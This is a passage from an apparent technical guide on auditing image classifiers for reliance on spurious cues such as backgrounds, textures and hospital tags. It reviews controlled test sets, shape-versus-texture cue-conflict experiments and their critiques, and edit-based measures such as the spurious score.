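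Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one that made the model predict the background's class. This figure is a worst case over many attempts, so it doesn't measure the average effect.

Recent models still show the effect. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, made 1,137 empty backgrounds by removing the objects from ImageNet photographs and filling the holes with software. They then inserted objects from 918 classes, from close relatives of the original object to unrelated things. Across 35 models, accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most closely related ones. The models included CLIP, a vision-language model that is trained to match images with captions and classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a hen".

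All the pictures in this comparison are composites, so pasting alone can't explain the decline. The decline also persisted after the researchers controlled for object size, object position and visible seams. They warn against counting the drop from the original photographs as part of the effect, because even the most closely related composites went through the same processing.

Accuracy rose with distance on a minority of backgrounds, however. This happened more often on scenes with people's belongings or buildings than on nature scenes. The researchers measured relatedness using the internal class representations of ten image classifiers, and the curve looked different when they used a dictionary's hierarchy of concepts instead. The decline therefore applies to backgrounds from classes that classifiers represent as similar, which are not always the ones a person would call related.

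New photographs avoid the traces of editing. For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues (2019) had people photograph household objects at home, with random instructions for the background, the viewpoint and the object's rotation. The collection has 50,000 images from 313 classes, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet. Image classifiers of the time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. Because the instructions broke the usual link between the object and all three cues at once, the drop doesn't measure how much each cue contributed.

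Sorting existing photographs takes less work than creating new ones. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife observations, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they kept the backgrounds on which one CLIP model did best and worst, provided that its accuracy on the two differed by more than 5 percentage points. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 classes, with 7,174 "easy" and 5,926 "hard" photographs. For example, polar bears are easy on snow (97.62% correct) and hard on grass (70.91%).

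The table gives some of their results. ViT stands for vision transformer, a common type of network. L is a larger model than B, and the number is the width in pixels of the patches the network divides the image into.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the groups | LAION-400M | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's collection | 69.13% | 45.62% | 23.51 |
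| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.36% | 64.24% | 16.12 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 85.38% | 70.28% | 15.10 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.84% | 64.36% | 15.48 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.97% | 74.98% | 9.99 |

Accuracy drops most for the model whose results were used to choose the groups. This is partly a selection effect, because photographs that the model got wrong by chance helped to get their background classed as hard. An auditor who groups images by a model's accuracy should measure the drop on new images or, as Wang and colleagues also did, on other models.

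In medicine, the natural test is to run the classifier on images from a new hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana, with a wide interval of 0.745 to 0.885. Its training set had no Indiana images, so it could not have learned how common pneumonia was there. Hospitals also differ in their machines, patients and labelling habits, so the drop alone doesn't show that the network had used the hospital as a cue. Zech and colleagues' experiment with resampled training sets is better evidence.

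### When accuracy falls for another reason

The most common mistake in interpreting a controlled test is to attribute the whole drop in accuracy to reliance on the cue. Images with rare combinations of label and cue may be harder to classify anyway, or may differ from the rest in several ways. In CounterAnimal, flamingos are easier to classify on water than against the sky, but a flamingo against the sky is probably flying, which also changes its outline.

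*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) used attribution maps to sort a CLIP model's errors on CounterAnimal by whether the background or the animal had driven them. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the share traced to the background was almost the same, at 6.23% and 7.26%. In most of the errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

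Sorting errors this way can miss some reliance on the background. The usual background can help a model classify an animal correctly. Without it, the model may mistake a jaguar for a cheetah while the map highlights only the animal. Agarwal and colleagues would attribute this error to the animal, although the model had been relying on the background. Their figures probably understate the background's role, but they are still good evidence that the drop has more than one cause.

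If every cell is full, the test set itself offers a partial remedy. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives these accuracies for a CLIP model on Waterbirds:

| Bird | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbird | 90.5% | 99.1% |

Waterbirds lose 18.2 points when they move to land. If land backgrounds merely made birds harder to see, landbirds would suffer there as well, but they do 8.6 points better on land than on water. Averaging the two differences gives

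(18.2 + 8.6) / 2 = 13.4 points

for the effect of a mismatch between bird and background. The averaging cancels any general advantage of one background and any general difficulty of one kind of bird. It doesn't cancel a difficulty peculiar to one combination, such as a brown duck against brown undergrowth. In CounterAnimal, each animal has its own pair of backgrounds, so the subtraction usually isn't possible.

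Another remedy is to match the cells for difficulty. The auditor picks images in which the animals have similar sizes, poses and sharpness, then asks people who haven't been told about the suspected cue to label them. Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognise objects faster in familiar surroundings, but that missing context affects their answers much less than a network's. If people also make more mistakes in the rare cells, those images are probably harder, and the auditor should replace some of them before testing the model again.

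A comparison model trained on images where the cue doesn't predict the label can show whether versions of a large test set differ in difficulty for other reasons. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on Mixed-Rand, where the background carries no information about the object. It scored about 15% on images with only a background, where chance is 11%. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five versions of ImageNet-9 that contained the correct object. Those versions are therefore about equally hard for a network that has learned to ignore the background, which makes it more likely that the larger drops in ordinary networks' accuracy come from the background.

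It is also useful to compare the audited model with many ordinary ones, because better models tend to do better on all images. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) does this for 89 models, on images ranked within each class by how strongly they display spurious cues. It fits a line, β, that predicts a model's accuracy on the images with the weakest cues from its accuracy on those with the strongest. The measure is

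effective robustness = accuracy with weak cues − β(accuracy with strong cues)

A negative value means the model loses more accuracy than similarly accurate models. A value of zero doesn't rule out a shortcut, since all of the models may rely on the same one.

Such comparisons can change the ranking. Wang and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-trained models resist CounterAnimal's cues better than CLIP models do. In the table above, the CLIP ViT-L/14 and the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 have nearly the same accuracy on easy photographs, but the CLIP model is 4.7 points less accurate on hard ones, which supports the conclusion. The CLIP ViT-B/16 and the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32 don't support it, because their accuracy is almost identical on both easy and hard photographs.

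*From What to How* (2025) reports the opposite, that CLIP models resist spurious cues better than ordinary linear classifiers, and that larger CLIP models resist them better than smaller ones. Its distractors included 50 from an earlier study of spurious features in ImageNet, while Wang and colleagues chose their photographs based on a CLIP model's errors. The disagreement may come partly from which model's errors the researchers used to pick the cues. For an audit, it is safer to choose the cues before looking at any of the models' errors.

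The cleanest way to build these test sets is to vary one factor at a time. Agarwal and colleagues did this with a dataset called COVAR, starting from 50 images in each of 33 ImageNet classes. They used an image-editing model to put each object on 20 kinds of background, from beaches to kitchens, which gave 33,000 images. They then made 11 more versions of each image by changing the scale, viewpoint, crop, rotation or another factor, for 396,000 images in total.

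In COVAR, changing the background lowered a CLIP model's accuracy by an average of 23.78 points, but some classes lost almost nothing and others more than 50. An auditor should report the drop for each class, because the average is a poor guide to the drop in the class that matters in a particular application. COVAR's baseline is the original photographs, so the 23.78 points also include any accuracy lost because the editing model damaged the images. ImageNet-9's comparison would have subtracted that loss. The most direct version of this approach is to edit a single image and compare the model's outputs before and after.

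### More than one suspected cue

Waterbirds has one spurious cue, but real photographs usually contain several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each car appears against a city or country background, next to a city or country object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. The test set has equal numbers of images for each of the eight combinations of car, background and object.

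The researchers measured how far accuracy fell below the i.i.d. figure when only the background was unusual, when only the object was, and when both were. They compared standard training with several methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts. One was group DRO, the method that Waterbirds was built to test, which trains the network to do well on its worst cell. It needs labels for the cue, and Li and colleagues tried it with labels for one cue or both:

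| Training | I.i.d. accuracy | Lost with unusual background | Lost with unusual object | Lost with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When the researchers used background labels, the accuracy loss from an unusual background fell from 15.3 points to 4.2, but the loss from an unusual object more than doubled. Using object labels had the reverse effect. Li and colleagues named this pattern after the game Whac-A-Mole because reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on another. An auditor who tested only the background would have concluded that using background labels had nearly solved the problem.

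Worst-group accuracy alone would also have missed that each method increased the network's reliance on one of the cues. Accuracy is worst in the cells where both cues are unusual, and it rose there from 28.4% with standard training to 39.5% with background labels and 40.8% with object labels, so both methods would have looked like improvements. To see the increased reliance, the auditor has to look at the cells where only one cue is unusual.

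In the top row, the accuracy drops from an unusual background alone and an unusual object alone add up to 26.5 points, but the drop when both are unusual is 69.2 points. When only the background was misleading, the network could still use the object to get the right answer. A small drop in a test of one cue may therefore mean that the model has a second shortcut it can use instead.

The UrbanCars difference is large enough to detect even with a small test set. According to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, there are 500 test images, with about 125 in total in the two cells where only the object is unusual. Accuracy in those cells was 86.4% with standard training (95% interval 79% to 91%) and 69.1% with background labels (61% to 77%), and the intervals don't overlap. The training set also has 4,000 images of each kind of car, so class imbalance did not bias the network toward either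 label. Waterbirds has unequal classes, so some of the errors in its rare cells may come from a bias toward the more common label.

The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many pictures of cartons in ImageNet carry a Chinese watermark, and that adding such a watermark to other images makes networks predict "carton" more often. They measured reliance on the watermark partly by how much adding it raised accuracy on real cartons. Accuracy rose by 30 points with standard training and by 36 after training on repainted images to reduce the network's use of texture. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference amounts to three pictures. Some other differences were larger. One model pretrained on billions of Instagram images had a background gap of 10.39 points on ImageNet-9, compared with 5.36 for a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet,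 although the pretrained model did much better on a test with drawings and other renditions of objects.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that in practice any collection of edited images covers only some of the shortcuts in the data, and that researchers still lack a theory of when fixing one shortcut makes another worse.

Crossing all the suspected cues with one another would be safest, but each yes-or-no cue doubles the number of cells. Two labels and five such cues make 64 cells, which would take 25,600 images at 400 per cell. A workable compromise is to cross the two or three strongest candidates from the earlier checks and test the others one at a time. If the developers then retrain the model to remove one shortcut, the auditor should repeat the tests for every cue on the list, including those the model passed.

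## Cue-conflict experiments

When a classifier has only two labels, a controlled test set can't show whether a mistake came from a shortcut or a guess. For example, a model that labels a waterbird on land as a landbird may have followed the background, or it may have failed to make out the bird and guessed. A cue-conflict experiment separates these explanations by using more classes. Each image combines one cue from one class with a second cue from another, and the tester records which class the model picks. With 16 classes, a model that guesses at random picks the second cue's class in about one in 16 images. If a model does so much more often, the second cue is influencing its answers.

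### The shape and texture experiment

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from the study in which Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet. They wanted to know whether networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects by shape or by texture. When they removed the texture, by turning photographs into black silhouettes or line drawings, the networks did much worse than people. But the networks had never seen silhouettes or line drawings in training, so the unfamiliar style could have caused the errors. Geirhos and colleagues therefore wanted images that contain both cues and look more like photographs. They made them as follows:

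1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes, such as bear, bottle, car, cat, clock and elephant.
2. They collected 48 texture images, three per class. For animals these were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. For man-made objects they were pictures of many copies side by side, such as a crowd of bottles.
3. They replaced any picture that one of their four test networks misclassified, so that every network could recognise each source image on its own.
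4. They combined the pictures by style transfer, an algorithm that produces an image with the layout of one picture and the local patterns of another. It measures both with the features of a trained network.
5. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape class with a texture class, 1,280 in total. In 80 of these the two classes were the same, which left 1,200 real conflicts.

Ten people then classified the images in a laboratory. In each trial, they saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, the image for 200 milliseconds and visual noise for another 200. The noise limits further processing in the brain, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. Participants had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons, and the researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers mapped the 1,000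 ImageNet classes onto the same 16 categories.

The result is a ratio that ignores all answers matching neither cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% for an image of a cat with an elephant's skin, and its top three answers included no kind of cat. Other participants saw the same images with different instructions. Those told to ignore texture answered almost exactly as the first group had, and those told to ignore shape still mostly chose the category that matched the shape.

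To find out whether the training images were responsible, Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, their name for the repainted photographs. Its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The two networks have the same architecture, so the ordinary one's low score must come at least partly from its training data. The researchers repainted the photographs with a different style-transfer algorithm from the one they used for the conflict images, so the result doesn't depend on a single algorithm. The result also supports the test itself, because the score changed when they changed the training in a way that should affect it.

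The new network was less accurate on ordinary photographs, scoring 60.2% on ImageNet instead of 76.1%. Training on both versions of ImageNet and then again on the ordinary version raised accuracy to 76.7%. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) later measured this network's shape bias at 22.9%, compared with 22.2% for the network trained only on ordinary ImageNet. A stronger preference for shape therefore can't explain the gain in accuracy.

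### Objections to the images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raised three objections to the experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. One is that the texture covers the whole image, including the originally white background. A convolutional network collects evidence from every part of the image, so more of the image supports the texture class than the shape class.

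Other researchers have tested this by masking the background. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks had a shape bias of 66% when the background was masked. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) compared masked and unmasked conflict images on 86 models. Using a version of the score corrected for accuracy, they found that masking consistently and substantially increased shape bias. It raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did, although masking does not change the network.

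The 66% is not a corrected value of the 22%, however, because masking removes texture and also strengthens the shape cue by making the object's outline stand out against a blank background. The result also depends on how researchers apply the texture to the object. As a control, Geirhos and colleagues filled plain silhouettes with texture on a white background, and the networks still preferred texture, though less strongly than on the main images. A filled silhouette lacks the contours inside the object, such as a cat's eyes, whereas style transfer keeps them. *Signal Strength and Noise* gives this as the likely reason its own result was different.

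Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, faded out the background of the style-transfer images in steps. They scored models on sets of three images: a reference image, one that matches its shape, and one that matches its texture. Shape bias rose at every step in all their models, but an ordinary ResNet-50 became only slightly shape-biased once the background was completely white.

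Shape bias therefore depends on both the model and the images. A single percentage could measure the model's general preference only if the two cues were equally strong in the images, and nobody has a neutral way to define equal strength. Fading one cue in steps, as Tartaglini and colleagues did, is more informative because it shows how strong the cue has to be before the model follows it.

Burgert and colleagues also object that the "texture" includes other cues. It carries the colours of its source image and, if that image shows a crowd of chairs, pieces of chair. When Kim and colleagues compared networks' accuracy class by class, accuracy on the stylised textures was correlated with accuracy on images that contained only shape, a sign that the textures carry some shape information. Some answers that count as texture choices may therefore be responses to small shapes.

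The last objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to match shapes. Burgert and colleagues used written class names in their own study, but that study had no conflict images, so it doesn't show how much the icons raised the human score.

### REFINED-BIAS and what people can recognise

Kim and colleagues built a replacement dataset called REFINED-BIAS, in which each image contains only one of the cues. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. Each class has 300 images. The researchers made each shape image by cutting out the object, blurring its surface, and drawing its contours in white on black. They made each texture image by cropping patches from inside the object and rearranging them.

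They then measured how often networks and people could identify each cue. The network figures are averages over ImageNet-trained convolutional networks that could answer with any of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Fleiss' kappa measures how far people agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Images | Cue | Network accuracy | Human accuracy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
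| Old conflict images | Shape | 4% | 78% | 0.73 |
| Old conflict images | Texture | 21% | 42% | 0.29 |
| REFINED-BIAS | Shape | 46% | 99% | 0.98 |
| REFINED-BIAS | Texture | 63% | 87% | 0.80 |

Given the 42%, people in the original experiment may have chosen shape partly because they couldn't recognise the texture. Geirhos and colleagues concluded from their instruction controls that people find it extremely difficult to ignore shape. But people who can't tell which class a texture came from will choose the shape even when told not to, because it is the only cue they recognise. The 95.9% may therefore partly reflect how easy each cue was to recognise. The two human studies aren't strictly comparable, since the 22 people who saw the old images had to name two classes for each image and the 66 who saw REFINED-BIAS had to name only one. Even so, the 36-point gap between shape and texture on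 the old images is large enough to matter.

Geirhos and colleagues had acknowledged part of this in a footnote, which says that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. They chose style transfer over sketches to avoid images that are foreign to the networks, but the networks identify the shape class in only 4% of the resulting images, which also weakens the case for that choice. On REFINED-BIAS, whose shape images are line drawings, the figure is 46%. Part of this improvement arises because Kim and colleagues picked classes that are easy to recognise by the cue in question.

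REFINED-BIAS uses images with no conflict between shape and texture, so it tests how well a network can use each cue alone. The shape images and the texture images come from different classes, so comparing results between them depends on which classes the researchers chose. When they tried classes without a distinctive shape or texture, the expected effects of shape-promoting training were no longer statistically significant. They acknowledge that their contours may miss some three-dimensional form and that nobody can yet remove every trace of shape from a texture.

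### Objections to the score

A network that gets the shape class right on 8% of the images and the texture class on 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that gets 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues use this example to show that shape bias doesn't measure how often a network gets either class right. Shape bias can also rise because a network has become worse at texture but no better at shape.

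Their results for adversarial training show that this is a practical problem. Adversarial training trains a network on images with tiny pixel changes calculated to mislead it. In the table, sensitivity is the measure Kim and colleagues use instead of accuracy on the REFINED-BIAS images. It is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the correct label's position in the network's ordering of all 1,000 labels. A correct label counts 1 in first place, ½ in second and 0.01 in hundredth.

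| ResNet-50 | Shape bias, old images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

By the old score, adversarial training more than tripled the network's preference for shape, but the network became worse at using either cue when an image contained only one. Doshi and colleagues independently found that stronger adversarial training raised shape bias without improving performance on a separate test of shape recognition.

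Kim and colleagues also compared several families of training methods. They reported that networks trained on shape-promoting images did not show the expected rise in shape bias when tested on the old images. This is weaker evidence against the benchmark. That family had only three networks, including the fine-tuned one whose shape bias had returned to 22.9%. None had been trained on Stylized-ImageNet alone, as the network with 81% shape bias in the original study had been.

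The easiest remedy for the ratio is to report the missing information next to it. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, define

cue accuracy = shape accuracy + texture accuracy

and give it alongside shape bias. They point out that a model could reach a perfect shape bias just by mislabelling every image it would have classified by texture, but its cue accuracy would fall. Geirhos was one of the authors, so this comes closest to a reply from the original team, though it predates the critiques of 2025 and 2026. The original study had also plotted the share of answers that matched either cue, but most later comparisons quote only the ratio.

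Restricting the labels is a separate problem. Suppose a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third, and the tester allows only cat and dog. The test then records "cat", although the network's normal output would be "rabbit". On the old images, the restriction raises the average shape accuracy of convolutional networks from 4% to 20% and their texture accuracy from 21% to 30%.

The effect on the ratio varies widely between networks. In Kim and colleagues' own tables, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a shape bias of 18 to 19% with all labels and 22% with restricted labels, so the original finding doesn't depend on the restriction. The adversarially trained network above has a shape bias of 90% with all labels and 74% with restricted labels. Restricting the labels makes sense when comparing networks with people, because the people had only 16 icons to choose from. For an audit of one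 model, the full set of labels is better because it shows what the model would output.

Another weakness is the small number of source pictures. The 1,200 conflict images reuse 48 textures, about 25 times each, so they are not independent. A result for "bottle texture", for example, depends on three photographs.

### Local contours and overall shape

A network with a high shape bias may be responding to local contours rather than the overall shape of an object. Doshi and colleagues tested this with visual anagrams. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both arrangements correctly. It can't do this by counting patches, because both pictures contain the same ones. With nine classes, random guessing would succeed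 on 1 pair in 81.

An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, and none of the BagNets scored above 5.5%. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match images with text, scored 77.8% with about the same ImageNet accuracy. Training on stylised images raised shape bias sharply but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Across all 86 models, the correlation between shape bias and anagram score was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

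Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, found a similar discrepancy. They trained networks on images that started out blurred, pale and low in contrast and gradually became clear, following the development of human sight. One such network reached a shape bias of 90%, within the human range. They also tested networks on scenes whose elements together form a large abstract shape. Even the best of these networks, a ResNet-50 trained on the developmental sequence, identified the shape in only 36.2% of cases, compared with 14.3% for a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images and 8.7% for an ordinary one. An auditor who wants a classifier to use overall shape therefore needs a test like the anagrams as well as a conflict test.

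### Does the original finding still hold?

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, defends the conclusion that convolutional networks prefer texture, but agrees that the textured backgrounds in the original images are a flaw. He trained networks to tell striped squares from dotted circles. Texture appeared only on the object, at random sizes and positions, and either cue was enough to solve the task. When he swapped the textures, the networks classified by texture and their accuracy fell sharply. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

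This answers the objection about the background, but in a very different setting. Kayyam trained the networks from scratch on 5,000 small drawings in which both cues predicted the label perfectly. The experiment therefore shows which cue a new network picks up under those conditions, not which cue an ImageNet network uses on photographs. Kayyam attributes the preference to the architecture of convolutional networks, but a network without convolutions also did better with texture alone, and Geirhos and colleagues had raised the score from 22% to 81% by changing only the training images.

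The comparisons in the original study have held up better than its percentages. Given the same images and labels, ordinary ImageNet networks choose the texture class far more often than people or a network trained on stylised images do. The size of the gap between people and ordinary networks is uncertain because people had trouble recognising the textures. The general claim that these networks recognise objects by texture needs a different kind of evidence.

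### Designing a conflict test for another cue

The same procedure works for any two cues that a tester can combine in one image. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues built seven such tests for vision-language models, which answer written questions about images (*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, 2026). In one test, a word naming one class is printed over a photograph of another class. In others, the foreground conflicts with the background, or coarse structure conflicts with fine detail.

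Their design corrects some of the earlier weaknesses. They used every ordered pair of 16 classes, with seven images per pair in each two-cue test, which gives 16 × 15 × 7 = 1,680 images. Every class appears equally often in each role, so a model that tends to answer "dog" regardless of the picture doesn't favour either cue. For more than two cues, the formula becomes

bias toward a cue = answers matching that cue / answers matching any of the cues

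With three cues, a model with no preference would choose each cue 33% of the time. The researchers also recorded how the model split its probability among the cues, because a model that is 51% sure of the texture gives the same answer as one that is 99% sure. For two cues, their fairness score is 1 − |2*q* − 1|, where *q* is the first cue's share of the probability the model gives to the two classes. A 55–45 split scores 0.9, and a 99–1 split scores 0.02.

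With a neutral question, people chose the object over the written word 67.5% of the time, Gemma-4-12B 93.4%, and InternVL3.5-8B 56.7%. Telling Gemma-4-12B to go by the text raised its share of text answers from 6.6% to 98.7%. Prompts had much less effect on the choice between coarse structure and fine detail. An auditor of a vision-language model should therefore use the product's own prompt, since the result may not apply to other prompts.

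A conflict image alone can't reveal whether a model ignored a cue or was unable to recognise it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, deal with this by testing a model on four sets of images:

- **Matched:** the object and the added cue go together as they did in training.
- **Conflict:** they point to different classes.
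- **Texture-suppressed:** the tester removes or weakens the added cue and leaves the object.
- **Object-suppressed:** the tester leaves the added cue and makes the object almost unrecognisable.

Their study laid a texture over the picture as the added cue, but the cue could also be a tag, a border or a colour cast. The tester measures how often the model predicts the object's class on the matched and texture-suppressed images, how often it predicts the texture's class on the object-suppressed images, and both rates on the conflict images.

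Park and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They controlled the cue's precision, *p*, which is the probability that the texture matches the object in training. At *p* = 0.10 the texture says nothing about the label, since one match in ten is chance. They took features from existing networks, trained a new last layer on them at each value of *p*, and averaged the results:

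| *p* | Matched: object | Conflict: object | Conflict: texture | Texture-suppressed: object | Object-suppressed: texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% | 10.7% |
| 0.50 | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 65.7% | 35.8% |
| 0.75 | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% | 48.0% |
| 1.00 | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% | 83.7% |

Accuracy in the matched column, which resembles an ordinary i.i.d. test, rises as the shortcut gets stronger. The conflict columns reveal the shortcut, and the suppressed sets help explain it. At *p* = 0.75, the classifiers classified 29.3% of the conflict images by texture, but without the texture they recognised objects almost as well as at *p* = 0.10. They had therefore learned to use the object, but the texture sometimes overrode it. At *p* = 1.00, accuracy without the texture fell to 35.6%, so these classifiers had also learned much less about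 the objects.

The classifiers trained at *p* = 0.10 and *p* = 1.00 can also serve as comparison models to check that the images detect reliance on the cue. The object-suppressed set is the least exact of the four because CIFAR-10 has no object outlines. Park and colleagues instead blurred and faded each photograph, then mixed 10% of the result with 90% texture.

Fine-tuning can invalidate an earlier test result. Park and colleagues also trained complete networks at *p* = 0.10, which classified 6.8% of conflict images by texture. After one more pass through training images in which texture and label were strongly linked, this rose to 82.7%. The auditor should therefore repeat the test on the final version of a model.

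### Preference is not reliance

A conflict test measures which cue determines the answer when two cues suggest different classes, but in ordinary images they usually suggest the same class. A network can always follow texture in the test and still use shape on ordinary images. Suppose a network gives 3 points to the class that the texture suggests and 2 points to the class that the shape suggests, and chooses the class with the most points. On conflict images it always chooses the texture class, so its shape bias is 0%. On an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" gets all 5 points. If someone removes the texture, "cat" still gets 2 points, and the answer stays correct as long as no other class has more.

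The network therefore classifies by texture when the cues conflict, but it doesn't need texture to recognise the cat. If its texture weight fell from 3 to 1.9, its shape bias would rise from 0% to 100%, even though it would still use both cues. Real networks are more complicated, but Burgert and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy on photographs when they smoothed away the texture.

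A model that prefers the intended cue may still rely on a shortcut. Suppose a network adds 3 points to a class's score when the shape matches and 2 when the texture matches. It would choose the shape in every conflict test, but it could still depend on texture in photographs where the object is half hidden and its shape provides little evidence. In the original experiment, ResNet-50 chose the texture in 78% of the answers that matched either cue. To find out how much the network depends on texture in ordinary photographs, an auditor would have to weaken the texture in those photographs and measure how the output changes.

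## Changing one cue at a time and measuring the output

To measure how much a model depends on a cue in ordinary images, the auditor changes that cue, leaves the rest of the image unchanged, and runs the model on both versions. In this paired test, both versions show the same patient or the same cow in the same pose, so any difference in the output comes from the edit. A controlled test set compares different pictures, so accuracy may fall because some pictures are harder.

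The auditor can add the cue to images that lack it or remove it from images that have it, and the two tests may give different results. A classifier might label any X-ray with a chest drain as "collapsed lung" but still recognise most collapsed lungs after the drain is removed, because the lung itself provides enough evidence. Neither test requires the correct diagnosis, since the auditor only compares the model's outputs with each other.

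### The spurious score

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanation methods would reveal a model's reliance on a cue. They needed models that definitely relied on one, so they made training sets in which a cue identified one of the classes. For example, they sorted hand X-rays into five stages of bone development and pasted a hospital tag onto every "pre-puberty" image. Their other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background, and they also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

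They checked each model's reliance with a measure called the spurious score. The tester takes images that don't contain the cue and that the model doesn't already assign to the cue's class, adds the cue, and counts how many switch:

spurious score = images that switch to the cue's class / images tested

The test has to exclude images that the model already assigns to that class. If a model labelled 900 of 1,000 untagged images "pre-puberty", at least 90% would probably still have that label after tagging, even if the model ignored the tag.

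Adebayo and colleagues classed a model as "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for any of the three cues, and as "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. They chose these cut-offs to get clear cases for an experiment, and many real models would fall in between. If a model scores 0.4, the tag determines its answer on four images in ten, which would be unacceptable in a hospital. An auditor should therefore report the score itself, along with the average change in probability, because the score only counts changes that alter the label.

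### Control edits

In an invented example, an auditor has 500 hand X-rays without a hospital tag, none of which the model labels "pre-puberty". She pastes the tag into one copy of each X-ray and a blank patch of the same size, at the same position, into another.

| Edit | Images that switch to "pre-puberty" | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital tag | 430 of 500 | 0.86 | 0.83 to 0.89 |
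| Blank patch | 15 of 500 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.05 |

Pasting in a tag also covers part of the picture, adds straight edges, and may make the image unlike anything in the training data. Any of these could change the output, so the test needs a blank patch, which has the same side effects without the text. The blank patch switches only 15 images, so the tag's content accounts for most of the 0.86. If the patch had switched 400 images, the tag's score would still be 0.86, but only 0.06 of it would be beyond the effect of covering that spot.

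The interval for the tag extends below the 0.85 cut-off, so the auditor couldn't be sure that the model's true score was above it. The model clearly relies on the tag either way.

A blank patch can't show which property of the tag matters. The model may respond to this hospital's name or to any white letters in that corner. To find out, the auditor can paste in a tag with another hospital's name, then move the original tag to a different corner. If she paints over a real tag, she also needs a control, so she can paint over an equally large piece of background elsewhere in the same image.

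### Edits by generative models

Anyone can paste in a tag, but it is much harder to remove a pacemaker from an X-ray without leaving a hole. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, do this with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Their method, FastDiME, works as follows:

1. Train a diffusion model on images of the same kind, and train a separate classifier to detect the suspected cue.
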